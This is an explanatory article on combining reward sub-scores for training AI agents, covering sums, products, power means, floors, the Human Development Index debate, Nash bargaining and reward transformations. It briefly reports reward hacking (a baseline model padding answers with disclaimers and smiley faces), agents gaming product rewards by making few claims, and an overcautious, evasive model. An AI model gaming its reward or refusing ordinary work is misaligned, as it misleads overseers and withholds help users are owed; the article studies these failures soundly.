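Products of many factors below 1 also become small. Ten factors of 0.9 multiply to 0.35 and thirty multiply to 0.04, although their geometric mean is 0.9 in both cases. Products accumulated over the steps of a run shrink in the same way. If every response has the same number of factors, the shrinkage does not affect the ranking. But if each factual claim in a report contributes its own factor, every claim that scores below 1 lowers the product, and the agent scores highest by making very few claims.

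### When several factors are zero

If one factor is zero and the rest are 1, raising the zero factor increases the reward at the highest possible rate, and changing any other factor has no effect. The only incentive is to fix the failure, which may be what the developer wants. If two factors are zero, changing any single factor leaves the reward at zero. For example, a response that improves from (0, 0, 1) to (0.8, 0, 1) still gets zero, so optimisation does not favour the improvement.

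If a model early in training meets each of ten pass-or-fail requirements 30% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten about six times in a million. The product of the scores is 0 for every other response. In a GRPO group of eight responses, the chance that even one succeeds is about 1 in 21,000, so nearly every group provides no training signal. The same product can be effective later in training, because once the model meets each requirement 90% of the time, 35% of responses succeed and about 97% of groups contain at least one success.

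Multiplying scores does not always slow learning. *Self-Harmony* (2025) compared a weighted sum with a product of the same components, setting the sum's weights to match each component's proportional influence in the product. The two reached similar final performance on a set of mathematics problems, and the product improved slightly faster early on. Matching the penalties for format and diversity violations probably made the two rewards rank most responses alike, so the comparison is little evidence about products that are often zero.

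### What a floor repairs and what it gives away

Developers often add a small positive number $\varepsilon$ to each factor to restore the learning signal. With two sub-scores, the result is

$$(s_1 + \varepsilon)(s_2 + \varepsilon) = s_1 s_2 + \varepsilon (s_1 + s_2) + \varepsilon^2 .$$

The last term is the same for every response, so adding the floor is equivalent to adding $\varepsilon$ times the plain sum to the product. When both scores are zero, the sum still rewards an improvement in either one. Under GRPO, even a very small $\varepsilon$ produces full-sized advantages when nothing else separates the responses.

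The sum also lets a high score make up for a low one again, and it has more influence as $\varepsilon$ grows. In the extreme, this reverses the ranking of (1, 5) and (2, 3). The two outcomes tie at $\varepsilon = 1$, and (1, 5) wins for any larger value, as it does under a sum.

Another version raises any factor below a floor $\delta$ to $\delta$. The table gives the geometric mean for a response that gets 0 on one sub-score and 1 on all the others.

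| Floor $\delta$ | 3 sub-scores | 10 sub-scores |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.79 |

Even a very small floor on sub-scores can remove most of the veto that a zero would have. With ten sub-scores and a floor of 0.0001, a response that fails one criterion and scores 1 on the other nine still beats a response that scores 0.39 on all ten.

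*OneTrans-GSR* (2026), from ByteDance, uses the floor of 0.0001 in a shopping recommender. The model chooses a slate, an ordered list of items to show a customer. Reward models score each slate for clicks, orders, sales value and repeat purchases, and training uses a weighted geometric mean of the four scores. The developers chose the geometric mean so that a high score on one objective would not offset a low score on another, and added the floor so that one low score could not reduce the reward to zero.

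For each customer request, the model samples 32 slates, and the developers rescale each objective so that the worst slate gets 0 and the best gets about 1. The worst slate for clicks therefore gets the floor value, even if all 32 are nearly equal on clicks. With four equal weights, a slate that is worst on clicks and best on the other three objectives would get a reward of 0.1. If all 32 slates tie on one objective, they all get 0 on it, and without the floor every reward in the group would be zero and the signal would be lost.

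In offline tests, *OneTrans-GSR* compared its geometric-mean policy with one trained by GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, which standardises each reward before adding them. Relative to the slates the previous system had shown, the geometric-mean policy gained 0.31 on predicted orders and 0.29 on predicted sales value, against 0.25 and 0.11 for GDPO. GDPO gained more on clicks, 0.15 against 0.08. One possible explanation is that the sum let easy gains in clicks make up for weaker sales. But these figures are reward-model scores rather than measurements of customers' behaviour, and GDPO's 0.11 gain in sales value had a standard deviation of 0.11 across three days. A live test found higher sales, but it compared the whole new system with the old one, so it cannot isolate the effect of the aggregation rule.

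### The Human Development Index

The best-known public argument about adding and multiplying scores concerns the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines life expectancy, education and income per head. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published it since 1990. The HDI was the arithmetic mean of three sub-scores until 2010, when UNDP switched to a geometric mean. UNDP's *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index* explains the change. The arithmetic mean treated the three dimensions as perfect substitutes, which critics had called one of its most serious faults. Rodríguez (2010), then head of research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, defended the new formula in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*. The longer version of the article gives the example of a country after a health crisis such as an HIV epidemic. Health should then matter more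 to the country, but under the old formula the weight on health stayed the same.

Each sub-score is (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum), with income converted to logarithms first. The 2010 minimums were 20 years of life, no schooling, and an annual income of $163, the lowest on record for any country. China's sub-scores were 0.847 for life expectancy, 0.589 for education and 0.584 for income. Their geometric mean is 0.663, while their arithmetic mean is 0.673. The new formula lowered the index most for countries with uneven sub-scores, but UNDP found only a moderate effect on ranks.

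UNDP explains in its technical note that the minimum values affect percentage comparisons between countries, while the maximums do not, so it chose minimums that could stand for subsistence or a natural zero. In a related index of gender inequality, it entered 0.1% instead of zero for countries with no women in parliament, partly because a geometric mean cannot handle zeros and partly because women in those countries still had some political influence. With the same data, a floor of 1% would have raised those countries' scores for women by 47%.

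Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, objected to how the new formula trades income against life expectancy. He calculated how much extra annual income per person would keep a country's HDI constant if life expectancy fell by one year. The amount was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although the richest country's income was only 460 times the poorest's. Zimbabwe's HDI would therefore have risen if annual income had grown by 52 cents a person while life expectancy fell by a year.

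The percentage rule explains these numbers. For a country with life expectancy $L$ and income $Y$, an extra year raises the life sub-score by a proportion of $1/(L - 20)$. An extra dollar raises the income sub-score by a proportion of $1/(Y \ln(Y/163))$. The value of a year in dollars is the first divided by the second:

$$\frac{Y \ln (Y/163)}{L - 20} .$$

Under the geometric mean, an extra year of life in China, where income is $7,263 and life expectancy is 73.5 years, is worth about $515, or 7% of income. The old arithmetic mean, with the same minimums and maximums, would value a year at about 10% of income in every country. The two formulas give similar values for the richest countries but diverge for the poorest. Zimbabwe's income was just above the $163 minimum, so its income sub-score was close to zero, and a few extra cents raised it by a large percentage.

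Ravallion attributes the lower valuations to the geometric mean, because changing the minimums and maximums alone did not produce them. He adds that different bounds would have reduced the effect. Under the formula, an extra year of life expectancy is worth $0.50 in a country with an income of $176 and a life expectancy of 47. It would be worth $3.69 if the minimum income were $100 instead of $163.

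Rodríguez replied that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, not welfare or the value of a life. On this reading, the large differences show that extra income adds very little to capabilities in rich countries. He also argued that changing the formula had little practical effect. Sub-Saharan Africa's HDI was 62.3% of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

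Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that the exchange rates are the weights of the index, so nobody can object to perfect substitution while calling the exchange rates irrelevant. He agreed that perfect substitution was a fault but said an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty would relax it with less objectionable trade-offs. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, a later article in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, finds that Chakravarty's indices give more sensible trade-offs but that the HDI gives more sensible rankings of countries.

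Both findings can be true, because ranking countries and choosing what to improve are different uses of an index. A strange trade-off between sub-scores at the bottom of the scale may do little harm if nobody optimises the index. But in training, these trade-offs affect what an agent learns at every step, and its scores may be near the bottom early on. Ravallion's calculation is therefore a useful test of a composite objective. A developer can work out how much correctness the agent could give up for a small gain in its lowest sub-score, and ask whether anyone would accept that trade.

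### Nash's product and the fallback point

A product can also follow from stated principles, as Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, showed for two people who can cooperate in several ways. Each person has a utility function, a numerical scale of how much they want each outcome. Nash sets both utilities to zero for the outcome in which they do not cooperate. The units remain arbitrary, so multiplying one person's utilities by 10 must not affect the solution. He then makes three assumptions:

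- The solution is efficient, so no available outcome is better for both people.
- If the bargainers would choose an outcome from a large set, they would also choose it from any smaller set that contains it.
- If the set of available utilities is symmetric between the two people, the solution gives them equal utility.

Together these assumptions imply that the solution maximises $u_1 u_2$, the product of the two gains. Nash's proof first rescales the utilities so that the outcome with the highest product becomes (1, 1). The bargainers can use lotteries, so the set of available utilities is convex. This means no available outcome has utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, a point on the line between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The set therefore fits inside a symmetric square with (1, 1) in the middle of one side. Efficiency and symmetry make (1, 1) the solution for the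 square, and the second assumption makes it the solution for the original set too.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects. The product of their gains is highest when Bill trades a book, whip, ball and bat for a pen, toy and knife, which leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5. The total gain is 17, one less than the maximum. Ranking trades by the sum would put any trade with a total gain of 18 above this one, including a trade whose product is 0 because Bill gives only the book and gains 18 while Jack gains nothing.

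Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) showed in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* that a different set of four axioms gives a different unique solution. The case for a product therefore depends on accepting Nash's assumptions, which are harder to justify for sub-scores than for people. For example, correctness and brevity need not be treated equally just because the available scores happen to be symmetric.

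Nash's product also measures gains from a fixed fallback point and applies only to outcomes in which both people gain. A developer could choose a similar fallback, such as the current system's scores. Report D wins when the fallback is zero, but if the current system scores 0.5 on each of correctness, citation support and brevity, report A wins because it is the only one of the four that improves on all three.

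## Rules between the average and the worst score

The average, the geometric mean and the minimum pick three different winners from the four reports: B, D and A. All three rules belong to one family, the *power mean*,

$$M_p = \left( \frac{s_1^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n} \right)^{1/p} ,$$

in which a lower exponent $p$ gives low scores more influence. At $p = 1$ the formula is the average. It has no value at $p = 0$, but it approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, because $s^p$ is then close to $1 + p \ln s$ and the formula in effect averages logarithms. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. At $p = -10$, for example, report B's correctness of 0.25 contributes about a million to the sum inside the brackets, while each of its perfect scores contributes 1.

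| Exponent $p$ | A (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | B (0.25, 1, 1) | D (0.9, 0.9, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.600 | **0.750** | 0.733 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.694 | **0.711** |
| approaching 0 (geometric mean) | 0.600 | 0.630 | **0.687** |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.600 | 0.500 | **0.635** |
| −2 | **0.600** | 0.408 | 0.587 |
| −10 | **0.600** | 0.279 | 0.446 |
| approaching −∞ (minimum) | **0.600** | 0.250 | 0.400 |

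As $p$ falls, the highest-scoring report changes from B to D at about $p = 0.73$ and from D to A at about $p = -1.71$. Report C, which has a correctness of zero, still scores 0.44 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.017 at $p = 0.1$, but it scores zero once $p$ is zero or negative.

A near-zero score also lowers a power mean with a negative exponent much more than it lowers the geometric mean. When $p$ is negative, the power mean of $n$ scores cannot exceed the lowest score times $n^{1/|p|}$, so the harmonic mean of three scores is at most three times the lowest. A report with scores of (0.01, 1, 1) gets 0.03 under the harmonic mean and 0.215 under the geometric mean.

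The harmonic mean can also select some balanced outcomes that a product misses. Among (1, 0.3), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 1), the harmonic mean is highest for the middle outcome, at 0.50 compared with 0.46 for the other two, while the product is lowest for the middle outcome.

A developer can choose $p$ by looking at the exchange rates it implies between scores. A small rise in $s_i$ raises the power mean at the rate $\frac{1}{n}(M_p / s_i)^{1-p}$, so a unit of $s_i$ is worth $(s_j / s_i)^{1-p}$ units of $s_j$. In report D, a unit of brevity (now 0.4) is worth one unit of correctness (now 0.9) under the average, 2.25 under the geometric mean, 5.1 at $p = -1$ and 130 at $p = -5$. A $p$ of about −1 suits a developer who would give up at most five units of correctness for one of brevity in such a report.

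### What the minimum ignores

When the reward is the minimum of the scores, only the lowest score affects it. A report with scores of (0.9, 0.9, 0.4) gets the same reward as one with (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), so an optimiser can let correctness and sourcing fall to 0.4 without losing any reward. When several scores tie for lowest, as in report A, raising only one of them doesn't increase the reward. A model that improves one skill at a time may then get no extra reward until it has improved them all.

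Unlike taking the worst score, a power mean with a finite negative exponent raises the reward when any score improves, though improving a high score may raise it very little.

The minimum also depends on comparing levels across different sub-scores, so rescaling one sub-score can change which report ranks higher. When the linear brevity score reaches zero at 10,000 words, report D scores 0.4 for its 6,000 words and report A scores 0.6 for its 4,000. If the developer moves the zero to 20,000 words, D's brevity score rises to 0.7 and A's to 0.8. D's minimum is then 0.7 while A's is still 0.6, so D ranks higher although neither report has changed.

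The generalised Gini function is another compromise. It sorts the scores and gives the largest weight to the lowest. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it gives A 0.600, B 0.625 and D 0.650. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) point out in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that training on a function like this suits fixed preferences. If users' preferences are unknown or keep changing, the developer needs a set of different policies to choose from.

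### Asking people which formula fits

Decision theorists have developed questions that show whether a person's preferences fit a sum or a product. Panchal's engineering lectures, *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, present the conditions from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The conditions concern a *utility function*, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person prefers the gamble with the higher expected number.

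The questions have to involve gambles because plain rankings cannot distinguish the two forms. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) states that an additive function can represent a person's ranking if their trade-offs among any of the attributes never depend on the levels of the others. A product of positive scores meets this condition because it ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum of the scores' logarithms.

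The first condition is *utility independence*. One attribute is utility independent of another if a person's preferences between gambles on the first do not depend on the level of the second. Panchal's example is a fire department that sends two ladder trucks. An interviewer fixes the second truck's arrival at 6 minutes and asks what guaranteed arrival time for the first truck would be as good as a 50–50 chance of 1 or 5 minutes, then repeats the question with the second truck arriving at 8 minutes. If the answer stays the same for this and similar gambles, the first truck's time is utility independent of the second's.

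If the independence holds in both directions, the utility function for attributes $y$ and $z$ must have the form

$$u(y, z) = k_Y u_Y(y) + k_Z u_Z(z) + k_{YZ}\, u_Y(y)\, u_Z(z) ,$$

where $u_Y$ and $u_Z$ run from 0 to 1 and the three constants add up to 1. When $k_{YZ}$ is zero, this is a weighted sum. Otherwise, multiplying $u$ by a constant and adding 1 turns it into a product, so Keeney and Raiffa call the form multiplicative.

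The second condition, *additive independence*, picks out the sum. For the report-writing assistant, the question could offer two coin tosses:

- The first gives a report that is correct and well sourced, or one that is wrong and badly sourced.
- The second gives a report that is correct but badly sourced, or one that is wrong but well sourced.

Both tosses give a 50% chance of correctness and a 50% chance of good sourcing. A person whose utility is additive is indifferent between them, and indifference across all such pairs implies that the utility is additive. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* proves a version of this result for any number of attributes. Someone who prefers the first toss treats correctness and sourcing as complements, and $k_{YZ}$ is positive, while someone who prefers the second treats them as substitutes.

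Suppose a user says that a correct but unsourced report is as good as a 50% chance of the best report and a 50% chance of the worst. Then $k_Y$ is 0.5. If a wrong but well-sourced report is as good as a 10% chance of the best and a 90% chance of the worst, $k_Z$ is 0.1, which leaves 0.4 for $k_{YZ}$. This user's utility combines a sum and a product of the two scores. The plain product $s_1 \times s_2$ would fit only a user who thinks a correct but unsourced report is worthless.

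The fire department's answers did not fit a plain sum either. The fitted weights were 0.66 for the first truck and 0.19 for the second, plus an interaction term that makes the second truck's time count for more when the first is late. The second truck's effective weight rises from 0.19 if the first arrives at once to 0.34 if it takes 20 minutes. The trucks are partial substitutes, so moving the rule from a sum towards a product would have been the wrong direction.

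The number of questions can be kept manageable. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* gives a set of assumptions, one per attribute, that together imply an additive or multiplicative form. Each concerns a trade-off between two attributes or a gamble on one, so people can reasonably judge whether it holds for them. However, these tests assume that the attributes measure what the person cares about, and sub-scores often fail to measure that.

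Multiplying scores is also risky when they have no upper or lower limit. According to *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, a utility of one of the usual forms that is unbounded in both directions must be additive, or else the person's preferences over some attribute reverse. The reversal comes from negative factors, as in a plain product. The reward models that developers use to train language models often return scores with no such limits.

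### Transforming scores before adding them

One way to get product-like behaviour from such scores is to pass each one through a curve and add the results. If the curve is steep at low values and flat at high ones, a gain on a poor score adds more than the same gain on a good score. The power means also rank outcomes by a sum of transformed scores, using $s^p$ when $p$ is positive, $\ln s$ when it is zero and $-s^p$ when it is negative.

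In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derived a curve from the goal of training. Their reward models learn from human comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that people prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ at $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function. Wang and colleagues call a response "good" on a property if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The probability that $y$ is good is therefore $\sigma(r(y) - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reward of the reference response.

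The derivation compares the model developers want with the model training produces. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ before training. Developers want to sample only good responses from this initial model, so by Bayes' rule each response should have probability proportional to $\pi_0(y) \times P(\text{good} \mid y)$. The usual training objective is the expected reward $u$ minus a KL penalty. With a penalty strength of 1, the model that maximizes this objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y) \times e^{u(y)}$. The two models match if $u(y) = \ln P(\text{good} \mid y)$.

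With several properties, the aim is a response that is good on all of them. If the judgements are independent, the probability of that is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$u(y) = \sum_i \ln \sigma\big(r_i(y) - r_{i,\text{ref}}\big) .$$

Adding the transformed rewards therefore acts as a logical AND.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two responses. The first has a probability of 0.9 of being good on each of two properties, and the second has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Adding the raw rewards amounts to multiplying the odds, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 for the first response and (0.45/0.55) × 99 = 81 for the second. Training on the raw sum therefore leaves their relative probability unchanged. Adding the transformed rewards multiplies the probabilities instead, giving 0.81 and 0.4455, so training increases the probability of the first response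 relative to the second by a factor of about 1.8.

Odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 1, which is why raw rewards let one excellent score make up for a poor one. Raising a response's probability on one property from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies its odds by about 10 but the probability by only 1.01. A reward model probably cannot reliably distinguish two such responses, so the raw reward also gives a lot of weight to noise.

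#### The independence assumption

The formula assumes that, for a given prompt and response, judgements on different properties are independent of each other. This assumption can hold even if helpful responses are more harmful on average. It fails if, for example, the people who find a particular answer harmless are also the ones who find it helpful.

The independence assumption does not affect the ranking in the example. Two events with probabilities of 0.9 must occur together at least 80% of the time, while events with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99 can do so at most 45% of the time. The assumption could change the ranking in closer cases. If the judgements overlap as much as possible, the probability that a response is good on everything equals its lowest separate probability, so the logical AND is the minimum. If the judgements are independent, it is the product.

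#### Results

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless. They compared the transformed sum with weighted sums of the raw rewards, using weights from 0.1 to 0.9. They counted a response as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. Models trained on the transformed sum won more often at every distance from the starting model.

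It also won when the researchers skipped reinforcement learning and picked the best of up to 191 sampled responses. Wang and colleagues attribute this gain mainly to the AND effect, because responses picked this way stay fairly close to the starting model's usual behaviour and leave less room for reward hacking. The larger reward model learned from the same preference data as the reward models used in training, so it may share some of their mistakes. The models are also small and old by current standards.

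### The Inada transformation

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, a workshop paper, took their curve from economics. The *Inada conditions* describe a utility function that always rises but flattens out, with a slope that is infinite at zero and approaches zero for large amounts. The Inada reward transformation of a reward $r$ is

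$$\text{IRT}(r) = \begin{cases} U(r - \tau + 1) & \text{if } r > \tau \\ \beta\,(r - \tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau \end{cases} \qquad U(c) = \frac{c^{1-\gamma} - 1}{1 - \gamma} ,$$

with $U(c) = \ln c$ when $\gamma = 1$. The threshold $\tau$ marks a satisfactory reward, $\beta$ sets the penalty for falling below it, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly extra reward above it loses value.

Below the threshold the curve is a straight line, so there is no longer an infinite slope at zero and no veto. The main experiment transformed only the harmlessness reward, with $\tau = 0$, $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. A harmlessness score of −3 then counts as −6, so a helpfulness score of 6 is needed to offset it, compared with 3 under the plain sum.

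The researchers trained Gemma 2B, an open model from Google, and also used it as the starting point for the two reward models. They compared training on the transformed total with training on the plain sum, using a larger Gemma model to judge the answers. Excluding ties, the model trained on the transformed total won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. But 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so it won about 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and lost about 11%.

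The ablations, which switch off one part of the curve at a time, give a less tidy picture.

| Version | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformation | 75% | 52% | 55% |
| No extra penalty below the threshold ($\beta = 1$) | 88% | 7% | 82% |
| No flattening above the threshold ($\gamma = 0$) | 65% | 60% | 52% |

Without the flattening of high scores, the average of the two win rates falls only from 63.5% to 62.5%, so in this experiment the flattening mostly traded some helpfulness for harmlessness. The other ablation removed the extra penalty for harmful answers, and the model became so evasive that its helpfulness win rate fell to 7%. This is odd, because removing that penalty should make a model less cautious.

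Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose the parameters from a grid of 24 settings, and nearby settings gave very different results. Raising $\beta$ from 2 to 3 without the flattening lowered the harmlessness win rate from 65% to 25%, even though it increased the penalty for harm. The researchers report one result per setting, so some of these differences may come from variation between training runs. The plain-sum model was also a weak baseline. Its sample answers include strings of disclaimers, smiley faces and "I hope this helps!", which the researchers describe as reward hacking. They did not compare the transformation with a sum that gave harmlessness more weight, as Wang and colleagues did.

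### Choosing the threshold

Both transformations require someone to decide what counts as good enough. Wang and colleagues' curve is nearly straight well below its reference value and nearly flat well above it, so a reference that is too high has almost no effect on how ordinary responses are ranked. If the reference is too low, the model stops improving while its responses are still poor. The references also act as weights, because lowering the reference for one reward makes that reward level off sooner and shifts optimisation towards the others.

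Wang and colleagues argue that no single threshold suits every prompt when rewards come from a Bradley–Terry model. Such a model fits only the differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every reward for just one prompt would fit the human comparisons equally well. A reward of zero could then mean an excellent answer to one question and a poor answer to another. They therefore set a separate reference for each prompt. When training for helpfulness alone, they used an estimate of the reward that 85% of the starting model's responses fall below. When training for harmlessness alone, they used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". When they kept the log-sigmoid curve but fixed the reference at zero for all prompts, the trained model did worse than one trained on the raw reward.

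Maura-Rivero and colleagues used one threshold for all prompts and found that zero worked best. They consider a threshold found by experiment more principled and scalable than one that depends on the prompt. There is reason to doubt this, because in their own grid, with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, moving the threshold from 0 to 5 cut the helpfulness win rate from 52% to 9%. The paper also lists better ways of choosing the threshold as future work. When rewards are learned from comparisons, Wang and colleagues' objection seems the stronger argument, but it applies less to a sub-score with a fixed meaning, such as the share of tests that a program passes.

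### Soft maximin for agents with several objectives

*Maximin* means choosing the option whose lowest score is highest. In the AI safety forum essay *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert propose a softer version for agents that pursue several objectives. Each objective is meant to guard against the excesses of the others. For example, an agent told to make people happy might confine them in comfort, but an objective for human autonomy would count heavily against that.

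One rule between the average and the worst score uses a curve on which gains have diminishing returns and losses become exponentially worse. In a toy problem where an agent carries bottles that can break, an agent using this curve learned faster than one that had to reach a safety threshold before trying to perform well. The smooth curve lets the agent learn about safety and performance together. A single toy problem is little evidence about more capable agents.

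Smith and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to scale the objectives relative to one another and where to put each zero point. Exponential penalties make both choices very important. Suppose a gain of $x$ counts as $\ln(1 + x)$ and a loss of $x$ counts as $-(e^x - 1)$. A gain of 4.6 on one objective then makes up for a loss of 1 on another, but a loss of 3 takes a gain of about 190 million. If a developer measured the second objective in units three times as large, that loss of 3 would become a loss of 1, and a gain of 4.6 would make up for it.

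Another problem is that the agent may never act, because with many objectives and a very cautious curve, almost any action may do some harm to one of them. Smith and colleagues suggest that this could sometimes be a good time for the agent to ask a person.

One commenter asked whether this was just single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. The reply was that these agents learn the value of an action for each objective separately and combine the values only when choosing what to do. The commenter's description does fit a composite reward, which combines the scores earlier. The commenter also saw advantages in keeping the scores separate, because people can then inspect them and change the formula while the agent is running.

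Another comment proposed a hybrid that puts safety objectives strictly ahead of performance objectives and uses smooth curves within each group. But if safety is a finely graded score, two actions will rarely tie on it, so performance will hardly ever affect the choice. To give performance a role, the developer would have to bring back a threshold for how much safety is enough.

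## Combining scores over whole runs and uncertain outcomes

The rules so far combine the sub-scores of one outcome into one number. An agent produces many outcomes of varying quality, so a developer also has to average over them, either before or after combining the sub-scores.

Suppose half of an erratic agent's reports are correct but unsourced, scoring (1, 0), and the other half are well sourced but wrong, scoring (0, 1). A steady agent's reports all score (0.4, 0.4). The developer can combine first, applying the rule to each report and then averaging the results, or average first, averaging each sub-score over all the reports and then applying the rule to the two averages.

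| Rule | Erratic agent, combining first | Erratic agent, averaging first | Steady agent, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Product | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Under the mean, the order of combining and averaging makes no difference. Under the other three rules, the steady agent wins if the developer combines the scores first, and the erratic agent wins if the developer averages them first.

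A weighted sum gives the same result whether the scores are combined before or after averaging over possible outcomes. *AETDICE* (2026) states this as a linear rule commuting with the expectation, the average weighted by probability. Only linear rules, with or without an added constant, always give a mixture of outcomes the average of its parts' scores, so any other rule gives different results for at least some mixtures.

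### Two criteria and when each fits

Both orders have names in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains agents on several reward signals at once. A *return* is the total reward from one run of the agent, here a list $\mathbf{G}$ with one total per objective. The *expected scalarised return* (ESR), $\mathbb{E}[f(\mathbf{G})]$, uses $f$ to combine the totals from each run into one score, then averages the scores over runs. The *scalarised expected return* (SER), $f(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}])$, averages each objective's total over runs before combining them.

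The choice between ESR and SER depends on whether people live with the result of a single run or with the average of many. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a treatment plan that trades a cure against side effects. ESR fits here because each patient cares about their own result. A plan may look balanced on average even though no patient gets a balanced result, for example if half are cured but suffer terrible side effects and the other half are comfortable but still ill. According to *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021), SER fits when the benefit comes from repeated runs. For example, a delivery company with monthly targets for fuel and punctuality may not mind if some trips are fast and others are economical.

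Like the patient, a reader of a research report depends on a single result, not the agent's average. Training with GRPO on a composite reward suits this case because the composite reward is calculated for each response before any averaging. If the agent is trained to maximize a product of averages instead, the value of a response depends on the agent's other responses. For example, if the agent averages 0.8 on correctness and 0.2 on sourcing, a small rise in average sourcing adds four times as much to the product as the same rise in average correctness, even if the rise comes from a report that already has excellent sources.

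### Why the product and the geometric mean disagree about gambles

The product and the geometric mean rank individual reports identically, but they can rank agents differently when quality varies. Suppose one agent always scores 0.8 on each of ten sub-scores, while another scores 0.95 on all ten half the time and 0.5 on all ten the other half, averaging 0.725 on each. If we combine the sub-scores within each report and then average across reports, the geometric mean gives the steady agent 0.8 and the variable one 0.725. The product gives the steady agent 0.107 and the variable one 0.300, nearly three times as much.

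With ten sub-scores, the product is the geometric mean raised to the tenth power, which widens the gaps between the best outcomes. A steady agent that scores 0.8 on every sub-score has a product of 0.107. Raising every sub-score to 0.95 multiplies the product by 5.6, to 0.599, while lowering every sub-score to 0.5 reduces it by less than 0.107. Averaging the product over runs therefore favours risk. Averaging its logarithm instead favours steadiness, and any chance of a zero sub-score makes that average minus infinity.

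If the developer averages each sub-score before combining the averages, the product and the geometric mean again give the same ranking, because the root comes last and cannot change the order.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for weighted sums in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His subject was how a group should weigh the interests of its members. The argument has three premises:

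- Each person's preferences between gambles follow the axioms of expected utility, so each person has a utility function.
- The group's preferences follow the same axioms.
- If every person is indifferent between two gambles, the group is indifferent too.

These premises imply that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant, but they do not determine the weights. The third premise means that the group's utility can depend only on the members' expected utilities. For a coin toss between two outcomes, the first premise puts each person's utility halfway between their utilities for the two outcomes, and the second premise does the same for the group's utility. The same reasoning works for any other odds, and only a linear function behaves this way for every gamble.

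A developer can substitute sub-scores for people. The third premise then requires the developer to be indifferent between any two agents with the same average on every sub-score. The erratic agent averages 0.5 on correctness and 0.5 on sourcing, so the developer would have to value it the same as an agent whose reports all score (0.5, 0.5). A developer who needs each report to be both correct and sourced will reject that. The third premise is another form of the additive independence test, and a product under ESR fails it. A product under SER satisfies the third premise but violates the second, because it values both (1, 0) and (0, 1) at 0 but a coin toss between them at 0.25.

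For people, there is a case for preferring the toss. The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi in 1967 that if only one of two people can have a benefit, tossing a coin is fairer than just giving it to one of them. Harsanyi's second premise rules out this preference when the group values the two results equally. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in AI alignment and decision theory, takes a similar view in his essays on geometric rationality. He proposes using the geometric mean of people's expected utilities, which is Nash's product with a fallback of zero. In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* (2022), he accepts that this breaks the *independence axiom*, the part of expected utility theory that rules out the preference for tossing, and argues for giving up the axiom.

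A group that gives up the axiom will keep tossing the coin unless it commits in advance to the first result. If the coin lands in favour of the first person and the group applies the geometric rule afresh, it values that result at 0 and another toss at 0.5, so it tosses again, and does the same after every toss.

Garrabrant's reply is strongest when the scores stand for people with claims to fair treatment, such as different users of one system. It gives little support for averaging first when the scores measure correctness and sourcing, which have no such claims. The better reason to reject Harsanyi's conclusion for these sub-scores is that his third premise does not fit them.

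### Steps, runs and totals

In a run with many steps, the developer can also apply the rule to the scores at each step and add up the results. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) calls this third option *returns of scalarised rewards*.

Suppose the erratic agent alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) for ten steps. The product of its scores is zero at every step, so the step products add up to 0, but its totals are (5, 5), with a product of 25. An agent that scores (0.4, 0.4) at every step gets 1.6 from adding the step products and 16 from multiplying the totals. The preferred agent again depends on whether scores are multiplied before or after they are added, even though no outcome here is uncertain.

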